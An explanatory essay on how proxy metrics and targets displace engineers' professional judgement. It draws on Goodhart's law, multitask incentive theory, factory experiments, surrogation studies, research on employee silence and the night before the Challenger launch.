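# Proxy metrics that displace professional judgement in technical organisations

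## What does it mean for a metric to displace professional judgement?

Organisations that build complicated systems or run dangerous ones count finished work, passed tests, injuries and signed forms, largely because the qualities they care about, such as safety or sound design, are hard to observe directly. A *proxy metric* is a countable quantity used in place of something that matters but is hard to measure. Proxy metrics can help people make decisions, but they can also end up replacing people's judgement, and writers on management have been describing how that happens since at least the 1950s.

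In a hypothetical case, a company makes battery packs for hospital ventilators. Before it ships a new design, its procedure requires forty passed tests and the test engineer's agreement. All forty tests pass, but the engineer is uneasy because one cell warmed faster than its neighbours late in a vibration run. The temperature stayed within limits, so the run counted as a pass, and none of the tests covers a pack that has spent the winter in an unheated storeroom. She asks for three more weeks. Her manager, whose bonus depends on shipping on the planned date, points to the forty passed tests, ships on time and gets the bonus.

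The company wants packs that do not fail on a ward, and it uses the count of passed tests as a proxy metric. A *target* is a level of a metric that managers tell people to reach, whether or not pay depends on it. Forty passes out of forty is a target, and so is the release date, though pay depends only on the date. The engineer's *professional judgement* is her trained assessment of this particular pack, including evidence that no metric records, like the warm cell. Her request for three weeks is an *objection*, a statement by someone doing or reviewing the work that it should stop, change or wait. The company has now reached *displacement*, the state in which a metric determines a decision that the organisation meant to make by judgement.

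The word "meant" matters here because the procedure called for the engineer's agreement, and a test count replaced it. If the company had decided in advance that forty passes were enough, the manager would have been applying a rule, perhaps a bad one. The definition also leaves open whether the engineer was right. The cell may have been harmless, and in some settings a well-chosen number beats an expert's hunch. Showing that a decision got worse because a metric settled it requires separate evidence.

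Displacement is easy to confuse with *gaming*, which means raising a metric in ways that do not improve what it stands for, such as rerunning a flaky test until it passes. Displacement occurred at the battery company even though nobody gamed the metric. The forty results are honest, and an auditor would find no falsified data. Gaming can also occur without displacement, as when someone pads the test results but a sceptical reviewer holds the release anyway. A company can therefore police cheating thoroughly without reducing displacement.

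If the engineer instead looks at the date, thinks of her bonus and keeps quiet, the same pack ships for the same reason, but the records contain no objection.

So far the metric has been a measured output that people feel pressure to raise. Required paperwork, which is either complete or incomplete, can displace judgement in the same way. Suppose the procedure also demands a signed hazard analysis, and a hurried engineer copies last year's, changes the part number and signs it. This is *paper compliance*, which means completing required documents without doing the thinking or checking they are supposed to record. The manager sees the signature and assumes the hazards have been analysed. In a folder of fifty forms, the copied one looks much like one that took a week to prepare.

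### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern each claimed

People discussing these problems usually cite *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Three people contributed to the current version of the idea, and each had rather different concerns.

According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, the British economist Charles Goodhart made what he later called a "throwaway remark" at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, where monetary economists were discussing money supply targets. He claimed that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that Goodhart did not have spurious correlations in mind. The regularity can be real, but it depends on the institutions in place when the data were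 collected, and a policy that relies on it can change how those institutions behave. Goodhart's original claim did not involve employees or cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have since read the remark much more broadly, and they use the name for several distinct ways in which putting pressure on a metric can go wrong.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, offered a formulation in the 1970s that is closer to life inside an organisation. Austin (1996) reprints it in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*. Campbell argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples shows both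 effects. Some American police departments were evaluated by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the indicator unreliable. They could also distort the administration of justice by using plea bargains to raise the rate. A burglar caught in the act might earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the district's unsolved burglaries, including, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed, some that he had not committed.

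Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His most interesting comparison is between vote counts and the census in Chicago. Vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions. If he was right, how a number is used is a better guide to how far to trust it than the safeguards around it.

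The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about audits of British universities. She observes that the auditors examine students' education less than they examine the institution's provision for it. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) argues that audits appear to test how well academics perform, but everyone involved knows that they test how amenable academics are to being audited.

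All three describe something that deteriorates under pressure, whether a statistic or the activity behind it. Displacement can happen without any deterioration. The forty battery tests may be as informative as when somebody wrote them, but they never covered cold storerooms. Goodhart's law explains why a metric may deserve less trust than it used to, which is a good reason to listen to the engineer, but her manager could overrule her using a metric that is as reliable as ever.

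### Measuring to inform and measuring to motivate

An obvious but difficult remedy is to restrict how a number is used. For example, a company could collect figures to learn from and promise never to judge anyone by them. Austin's book, which draws many of its examples from software development, is still a good explanation of why this is difficult.

Austin divides measurement by its purpose. *Motivational* measurement is meant to change what people do, through bonuses, promotion or the threat of dismissal. *Informational* measurement is meant to inform managers, and it works best when people behave as though nobody were measuring them. He divides informational measurement further. Some of it is used to improve a process, as when Frederick Taylor, the early theorist of factory efficiency, worked out how much a labourer should lift at a time to shift the most coal and iron ore in a day. Some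 is used for coordination, as when a print shop tracks its paper stocks so that it does not run out.

The same data can serve different purposes. Austin's example is a report on how far a software project has fallen behind schedule. A manager can use it to decide when to add people, how to run the next project better, or which project leader gets the largest pay rise. Whoever set up the system can seldom guarantee how a successor will use it, and the people who supply the figures know this. Austin concludes that a promise to use measurements in only one way is "not credible" unless trust between workers and managers is unusually high. Even if the promise is sincere, an engineer who half believes it is wise to prepare in case it lapses.

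He adds a point from V. F. Ridgway, who wrote in 1956 that people probably interpret even purely informational measures as definitions of what matters in the job. On that view, people start to adjust their work to a count before anyone attaches a reward to it. A reward adds further mechanisms, including the *multitask problem* (people put less effort into unmeasured work when an organisation measures and rewards only part of a job) and *surrogation* (people lose sight of the goal and act as though its measure were the goal).

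A status report differs from an altimeter because the people whose work it describes can influence what it shows. Austin makes this point in reply to advocates of measurement who compare a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments. He jokingly says the comparison needs gremlins who work the flaps and the fuel flow, and who also control what the dials show because they fear the pilot might replace them.

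Campbell had a similar worry about research. He urged researchers to evaluate policies and programmes but refuse to evaluate individual people, partly on moral grounds and partly, he admitted, out of cowardice, since administrators whose careers were at stake would sabotage the study. An outside researcher can refuse, but a firm keeps the figures after the study ends, and managers could later use them to evaluate individuals. In the chapter *Purely Informational Measurement* (hosted online by O'Reilly), Austin quotes the measurement expert E. G. Tilford, who thought that separating measurement from motivation would be tremendously successful but did not know how to do it.

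Austin allows two exceptions. The measures could be perfect, leaving no way to look good without doing good work, which he treats as a special case. Or the organisation's culture could make it unthinkable to judge people by the measures. His book can't establish how often either happens, or how often such promises fail, because he built his case from a wide range of other people's examples, an economic model and interviews with eight software measurement experts. He does explain well why a sensible person might discount such a promise.

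### Why organisations want the numbers anyway

This matters because organisations mostly can't do without counting. One reason is that an employer hiring an engineer can't specify in the employment contract everything the job will require, and the engineer soon knows things about the work that the employer doesn't. This makes it hard to check whether either side is getting what it agreed to, and a number helps somewhat. People who never meet can also use numbers to coordinate their work, and a head office can use them to compare sites it rarely visits.

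Behn (2003) collected the purposes that writers on public management have proposed for measuring performance. One pair of writers proposed holding organisations accountable, attaching consequences to results, helping citizens judge what they are getting and giving managers data for improvement. Another pair proposed planning, evaluation and organisational learning. In Austin's view, these lists are already a cause for concern, because they involve using the same figures both to inform and to motivate.

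Fairness is another reason to use metrics. A manager who promotes a friend and cites "judgement" is hard to challenge, and a published criterion at least gives the passed-over candidate some basis for an objection. The historian Theodore Porter built a general account of quantification on this sort of pressure in *Trust in Numbers* (Princeton University Press, first published 1995). He looked at officials who lacked the authority of having been elected and needed to show that their contestable decisions were not arbitrary. The more familiar explanation for the prestige of numbers is that they worked in the natural sciences and other fields copied them.

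His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, the military body that planned dams, harbours and flood works. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's economic figures on its authority alone, and it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railways began to attack that authority. Worse, the Corps fell into bitter conflict with other government agencies, notably the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation projects. Jerome Ravetz's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, *In Numbers We Trust*, describes how the Corps and the Bureau each had cost-benefit analyses to suit its own mandate, and how large and small farmers exploited the difference. After failing to negotiate common methods,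 the agencies turned to economic theory for rules that no single agency could be accused of inventing. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) points out that engineers were doing cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in.

French state engineers faced comparable demands to turn their judgement into rules, and they largely resisted. They did use calculation, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out in 1844 the theory of consumer surplus that later cost-benefit analysis builds on. In Hagendijk's summary of Porter's argument, they could resist because they formed a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state. They could calculate when it helped and use their discretion when it did not, because few outsiders could demand to see their working. Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, associates the American style with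 "a culture of pluralism, democracy, and distrust", so the pressure for rules had respectable sources.

Comparing the French and American professions cannot isolate distrust as the cause, because the two countries differ in many ways. The timing within the American case seems to me more persuasive, because the Corps's reliance on standard rules grew after powerful opponents appeared. The same logic fits the battery company. If a customer or regulator later asks why the pack shipped, the manager can show forty green results, which are much easier to produce as evidence than a cell that warmed slightly too fast.

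The rules did not remove judgement from the Corps's work either, but moved it into the assumptions, where an outsider would have more trouble finding it. A project needed a benefit-cost ratio above 1.0, but people fought over what counted as a benefit and how to classify a cost. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), from the blog Surfing Complexity, stresses that the resulting figures remained negotiable and shifted with the politics.

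Leaving experts to their own judgement has a mixed record. After serious scandals in the insurance industry, Victorian actuaries persuaded the British government to rely on their skill and on private understandings instead of standard accounts for insurance firms. They argued in part that too much openness would alarm the public. Ravetz traces the same closed style of regulation forward to Britain's "mad cow" epidemic, where the government's failures included never creating a database of the affected cattle and herds.

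## Why does rewarding a measure pull effort and attention away from quality?

The manager who shipped the battery packs may have known that the warm cell mattered but cared more about his bonus, or he may have sincerely believed that forty passed tests meant the pack was safe. Economists have mostly studied the first case, in work on the multitask problem, while accounting researchers have studied the second, in work on surrogation. The difference matters in practice because removing the bonus should change the manager's decision in the first case but might not in the second.

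Writers on management first described the calculating kind of response, in which people knowingly direct their effort to what is rewarded. Ridgway's 1956 article, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, includes a public employment agency that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers held many but spent too little time finding jobs for the people they interviewed. In 1975 Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, gave the pattern its best-known name in the title of his article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is the university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their publications. A professor who neglects her lectures there has understood the reward system correctly. Kerr partly blamed managers' attachment to objective criteria.

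Ridgway and Kerr argued mainly from examples. They did not work out how strong a reward should be, or when an employer should choose not to pay for something it can count.

### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why many employees whose output is easy to count earn a fixed wage. The standard economic theory of how to reward a worker whose effort is hard to see assumed that she had a single task. A stronger incentive gets more work out of her, but it also makes her income depend more on luck, and she wants compensation for the risk. By that theory, employers with good measures of output should tie pay closely to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation for the fixed wages is that most jobs contain several tasks, or one task with several sides, and employers can measure only some of them.

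In their model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost to her. The employer sees an imperfect measure of some tasks and pays a base wage plus a rate for each measured unit. She increases her effort on each task until a little more would cost her as much as it brings her. The employer anticipates this and chooses the rates that maximise total benefit minus the costs of her effort and the risk she bears.

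The effect depends on the tasks being *substitutes*, meaning that an hour on one makes the next hour on another harder, because the worker is tired or the day is nearly over. An employer who raises the reward for one task then unintentionally discourages the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In a footnote they mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to her students in 1989 to improve her performance rating. The multitask problem doesn't require such dishonesty, since a teacher who spends the whole year on basic skills may really have taught them.

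An engineering version makes the arithmetic visible. The numbers here are purely illustrative and do not come from Holmstrom and Milgrom. An engineer divides her effort between closing tickets, which are logged requests for a fix or a change, and checking designs. Call her effort on tickets t1 and her effort on checking t2. The company pays her a rate *a* for each unit of ticket work and cannot measure checking at all. She takes some pride in both, and values each at 1 per unit for its own sake. Her cost of effort is

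½(t1² + t2²) + 0.5 × t1 × t2.

The squared terms mean each task gets more tiring the more of it she does. The last term makes the tasks substitutes, since work on either one makes the other more tiring.

She stops adding ticket work when its extra cost, t1 + 0.5 × t2, equals what it brings her, 1 + *a*. She stops adding checking when t2 + 0.5 × t1 equals 1. Solving the two equations together gives

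t1 = (0.5 + *a*)/0.75 and t2 = (0.5 − 0.5*a*)/0.75.

Now suppose that a unit of ticket work is worth 1 to the company and a unit of checking is worth 3.

| Rate for tickets (*a*) | Ticket work (t1) | Checking (t2) | Total effort | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As the bonus rate rises from 0 to 1, she closes three times as many tickets, stops checking designs altogether, and puts in 50% more effort overall. The company gets 25% less value from her work, even before subtracting the bonus, but a manager who looks only at the ticket count sees a large improvement.

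This result depends, among other things, on checking being worth more than twice as much as ticket work. Each extra unit of ticket work reduces checking by half a unit, so if checking were worth only one and a half times as much, the company would gain from the bonus.

The loss of checking also depends on the tasks being substitutes. If they did not interact, the engineer would do one unit of each without a bonus, and a rate of 1 would double her ticket work and leave her checking unchanged. Some engineering tasks probably help each other. For example, somebody who has just checked a design can close the tickets about it more quickly. If the 0.5 in the cost formula becomes −0.5 to reflect that, the same bonus raises ticket work from 2 to 3.33 and checking from 2 to 2.67. To know whether a bonus will do harm, an organisation therefore has to find out how its own engineers' tasks interact,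 which it can't work out from a theory of pay.

The engineer checks her work without a bonus because she takes pride in it. If she took no pride in checking, she would do none anyway, and the company would lose nothing by paying for tickets. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that economists had usually assumed nobody works without incentive pay, which was a harmless simplification when workers had one task. With several tasks, it hides the risk that the employer will lose work conscientious people were already doing without a bonus.

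### Why the best bonus may be none

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best rate when an employer can measure one task and not the other:

*a* = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22)).

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C11 and C22 are how quickly each task gets harder for the worker as she does more of it, and C12 is how much harder each task gets as she does more of the other. C12/C22 is therefore the amount of unmeasured work she gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is the employer's gain from the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. The denominator reduces the rate when the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²).

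For the engineer, the top line is 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5. The company would do best to charge her for closing tickets, but that wouldn't work because she could close them without logging them. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when workers can freely lower their measured performance, the best rate can be zero, even if the measure is perfectly reliable. A more accurate ticket counter would not help this company, because its problem is the task it can't count.

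The engineer's example makes the bonus look better than it should, because it assumes that enough closed tickets can make up for missing checks. Once her checking has reached zero, a higher bonus rate only produces more tickets, and at a rate of about 1.67 the company is back to the value it had at the start. That could be a fair exchange for minor software features, but not for a hospital battery, where no number of closed tickets makes up for a design that catches fire.

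Holmstrom and Milgrom exclude this kind of exchange in their strongest result, which concerns a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if he neglects the unmeasured part entirely, and that he is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to spend all his time on punctuality, because only those hours earn extra. With no bonus, he divides his hours as the homeowner wishes. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

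The assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable makes that collapse sudden. The engineer's hours are only partly interchangeable, so her checking declines gradually. Under this more realistic assumption, how strongly an employer should reward a task still depends on how well the employer can measure everything else that competes for the same person's attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain some patterns in real contracts. They suggest that commercial builders often face penalties or bonuses for timing because commercial construction is more standardised than home renovation and buyers can specify and check quality. They concede that home renovation plans change so often that a timing clause might not last anyway. In American fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically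 had no explicit incentive. A franchisee, who owns the restaurant's long-term value, has more reason to protect it while pursuing sales than a manager with the same incentive would. These comparisons fit the theory, but other differences between owners and employees could explain them too.

The theory also suggests that an employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones. For engineers, that would mean rewarding some people for tickets while others check designs on a fixed salary. The model leaves out one drawback of this split, which is that people often discover what needs checking while they are fixing something.

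### What happened when factories paid for quantity

The theory is hard to test because researchers must observe quality that the employer does not. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, used secret inspectors to do this. The experiment ran in nine sessions between 2009 and 2012, with 126 workers at five manufacturers in Fujian, China. The workers packaged goods or did simple assembly on clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories counted each worker's output but sampled no more than 5% of it for quality, and did not record who made faulty items. The inspectors checked every item and traced each mistake to a worker. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

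After a few hours of ordinary work, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each item above an hourly target. The target averaged 24% above normal output, and bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker with herself.

The letter of encouragement alone raised output by 9.4% over ordinary hours, and the bonus raised it by 25.6%. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus increased the defect rate by 72.4% compared with hours when workers had only the letter. Across all their observations, a 1% rise in a worker's hourly output went with a 1.87% rise in her defect rate. When they compared each worker with herself, the letter alone produced no significant rise in defects, which suggests that people could speed up somewhat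 without getting careless.

The large percentage describes a small number of mistakes. The average defect rate, meaning the share of possible mistakes that workers actually made, was 0.9% in ordinary hours, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the raw averages for letter and bonus falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and the stronger results come from the analysis that adjusts for each worker's habits. Output minus defects still went up. On the raw averages, a worker with 100 chances to make a mistake in an hour would make 1.2 mistakes with the letter, while with the bonus she would have about 116 chances and make just under 1.9. A clock manufacturer might reasonably accept that, but for a ventilator battery it would depend entirely on what the mistakes were.

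The bonus's effect depended heavily on the existing pay system. In the three firms that paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percentage points more than the letter did, and the defect rate by 97.0%. In the two firms that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7 points more and defects did not rise significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) emphasise this difference, reporting a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on a flat rate.

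Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already near the limit of what they could produce. Piece rates may still harm quality. In their model, a worker on a piece rate has already shifted effort from quality to quantity before anyone offers a bonus, so she has less left to shift. The experiment can't show whether that had happened, because the two groups worked in different factories on different products, and nobody assigned the pay systems at random.

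Engineers usually earn salaries, so they are more like the flat-rate workers. But folding instruction sheets into boxes is very different from reviewing a design. Each bonus also lasted only about a day, while a company that ran such a scheme for years would have time to notice the returned goods.

### When quality holds up

Other studies have found little or no loss of quality, and some have found an improvement. Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, report that workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. John List worked on both this study and the Fujian one, so the conflicting results are unlikely to be due to a difference in outlook between rival groups of researchers. The paper's explanation is that workers who do not know how closely an employer can inspect their work may take a piece rate as a sign that the employer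 is good at monitoring, and so take more care.

If that explanation is right, the two results are compatible. The Fujian workers knew their factories' routines and had good reason to think nobody would trace a defect to them, whereas a new worker would have to guess. Hong and colleagues remark that some of the studies with more reassuring results used temporary or irregular workers, which makes the studies' practical relevance hard to judge. If uncertainty about monitoring protects quality, that protection should weaken as workers learn what their employer never checks.

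Whether unrewarded work suffers seems to depend heavily on whether anyone sees it. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, in which managers could observe the quality of the work and a quantity bonus did not detectably reduce it. In a study by Edward Lazear, windscreen installers had to replace faulty work at their own expense. Hong and colleagues also cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit reports on time. The reports came in much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, did not get worse, but their anonymous reports to the articles' authors became slightly shorter.

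Evidence from teaching, which is often used to illustrate the theory, is mixed. In experiments in Kenya and India that Hong and colleagues review, performance pay for teachers improved students' results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. Perhaps work on the rewarded tasks also helped with the others, or perhaps parents and head teachers could see enough of the teachers' other work to discourage neglect. Either explanation would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but the model also allows for harm, so it is hard to use for prediction unless somebody first measures how the tasks interact.

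Some evidence comes from professionals whose work is hard to inspect. Columbia Business School describes research on law firms by Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw, who found that partners concentrated on billable hours and spent too little time on leadership that would build the firm. The remedy was to reward leadership activities more strongly. Lawyers are more like engineers than packers are, because lawyers and engineers both have long training and plenty of discretion over their time. Training and discretion are not enough to stop people from responding to what the firm counts.

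In engineering, it matters who notices a skipped check, and when. A colleague who reads a design closely may notice at once that nobody considered cold weather. If nobody reads it closely, the flaw may appear two winters later, when the engineer has changed teams and no one connects it with her bonus. The second case is much more like the Fujian factories, where defects were not attributed to individual workers.

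### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In these cases, the worker knows the difference between what the employer counts and what it wants. The engineer who stops checking her work so she can close more tickets knows what she has given up. In surrogation, the person loses track of that difference. If a company wants loyal customers and tracks a satisfaction score, a shop manager begins to treat the score as loyalty. He may raise it by pleading with customers for top marks and believe that they have become more loyal.

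In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it represents. They drew on Kahneman and Frederick's theory of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, someone asked whether a pack is safe may instead answer whether it passed. In two experiments, managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less prone when it depended on several measures of the same goal.

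Using several measures may help because they sometimes conflict. If the satisfaction score rises while repeat purchases fall, a manager has to ask what he was trying to achieve. In the multitask model, adding measures also helps because the company can then pay for more of the job. Neither reason guarantees success. Ridgway pointed out in 1956 that people with many measures still have to decide how to divide their effort among them, and that combining the measures into one score creates its own problems.

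People may come to treat a measure as the goal even when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Surrogation*, a paper on the roles of measurement and cognitive effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to lead managers to do this, without any compensation attached. This supports Ridgway's suspicion about purely informational measures. Even if a company kept a promise never to reward people for a number, which Austin thought not credible, its staff could still come to see the number as the goal.

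The same research supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They scanned people processing phrases about measures and phrases about strategic objectives. The differences in brain activity resembled those between concrete and abstract words. That makes intuitive sense, since "95% of orders on time" is much easier to picture than "dependable service".

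Black and colleagues also found that greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation, and they take this as confirmation that thinking harder can reduce it. But this is only a correlation, and people who already understand that a measure is imperfect may take longer because they have more to think about. If so, telling others to slow down would not give them the same understanding. If effort does help, surrogation should get worse under deadlines, when technical organisations tend to consult their dashboards most.

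*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who took part in selecting the strategy were less likely to surrogate. Someone who has chosen a goal from among alternatives presumably remembers what it was and can recognise a measure as an attempt to capture it. This is harder for a manager who receives the goal and the measure together. A plausible but not established extension of this result is that flexible systems, which let people revise or drop a measure when it no longer fits, might also help, because using them requires people to compare the measure with the goal from time to time.

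These experiments are about managers and business strategy. Accounting researchers often run such studies with students or other volunteers who briefly play a manager and have neither a career in the company nor years of experience with its products. William Tayler co-wrote the 2012, 2013 and 2024 studies, so confirmation from unconnected groups would be valuable.

Engineers may be less prone to surrogation than the managers in these experiments. The test engineer at the battery company has handled the packs and knows what the forty tests leave out, partly because she helped to run them. Her manager sees only a list of passes, and his own manager may see a single green square. The experiments probably apply best to people like these two managers, who have had no contact with what the measure describes but often decide whether to ship.

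## How do demands for numbers silence engineers' objections?

The managers who decide whether the battery packs ship may never have handled one, so they rely on the test engineer to tell them what the forty tests missed. She may keep quiet because she expects to be penalised for speaking up or thinks it would make no difference. The schedule may leave her no time to find out why the cell ran warm. If she does object, her manager may reply that a concern without data doesn't count.

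A demand for numbers most obviously silences an objection when a manager responds to it by asking for data. An engineer who expects that response also has a reason not to object at all, and one with no time to run another test will have no data to bring.

### Why people keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that employees in many organisations withhold what they know about problems, more because of the organisation than because of individual timidity. In their model, managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best create procedures that discourage employees from reporting it. Employees compare experiences and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

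That article is theoretical, but Morrison and Milliken give some figures in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*. In an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Morrison and Milliken also interviewed working MBA students, 85% of whom had felt unable to raise some concern at work. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because most people with a few years' experience could probably remember one such occasion, but many of the students felt this way often.

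In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 employees why they stayed silent. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, which would damage relationships they valued. The third most common was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to a Harvard Business Review article excerpted by NYU Stern (2015). Milliken and her colleagues point out that silence can be a sensible choice for someone whose manager may react badly.

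People may also keep quiet without weighing the risks each time. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews in a large corporation and then surveys to study five beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. Employees may believe that speaking up harms a career, that a boss will take criticism of a process personally, and that nobody should embarrass the boss in public, go over the boss's head, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. Detert and Edmondson observe, in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, that people sometimes experience this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

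An engineer who believes she needs solid data before speaking up applies that rule to herself without her manager having to state it. It is less clear how much the belief matters. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) surveyed 1,032 employees of an investment firm and found that the belief significantly affected speaking up only in interaction with another factor. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* (Knoll et al., 2021) studied 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that colleagues can share such beliefs across a team or a whole organisation, which suggests that people partly learn them at work.

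Software engineers describe similar obstacles. *It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) reports ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist, and many involved military work, privacy, advertising or surveillance. These engineers had already recognised a problem, but their employer's incentives or their own insecure position often stopped them resolving it, and even relatively powerful engineers often failed. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems will not help much unless they also gain the power to act. The study can't show how often software firms ignore objections, because people who have a concern to report are not a cross-section of the profession.

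None of this research compared workplaces that rely heavily on metrics with workplaces that do not, so it explains why people stay silent better than it explains how numbers contribute to their silence. The best evidence on the role of numbers is a telephone conference whose participants later testified about it in detail.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped the space shuttle lift off. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in Utah under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Some Thiokol engineers suspected that cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, they learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might drop to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, with a launch due in the morning.

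The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what happened next. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers said they thought the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, heard a recommendation to delay and thought senior shuttle managers should know about it. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only some questions that needed looking into and decided not to pass them up, so the objection was already weaker, though no one had rejected it.

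A larger group joined a second call at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the primary O-ring (*blow-by*) and turned the grease behind it jet black. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew colder weather was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that a launch at 75°F (24°C) had also had blow-by. Boisjoly had inspected the parts from both flights, and replied that the cold one was much worse, with blacker grease over a longer stretch of the joint. They asked him again for data. He had none beyond what he had presented, and said he had been trying since October to get figures on how quickly the rubber springs back.

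Lack of time partly explains why he had no data. On 1 October his colleague Robert Ebeling had begun a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the O-ring task force, that the people assigned from manufacturing and quality had too much other work, and that the group was producing more instructional paperwork than engineering data. In January the engineers' lack of data counted against them, though their own company had done much to cause it.

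Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

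In Utah a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, read their reasons to the conference. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

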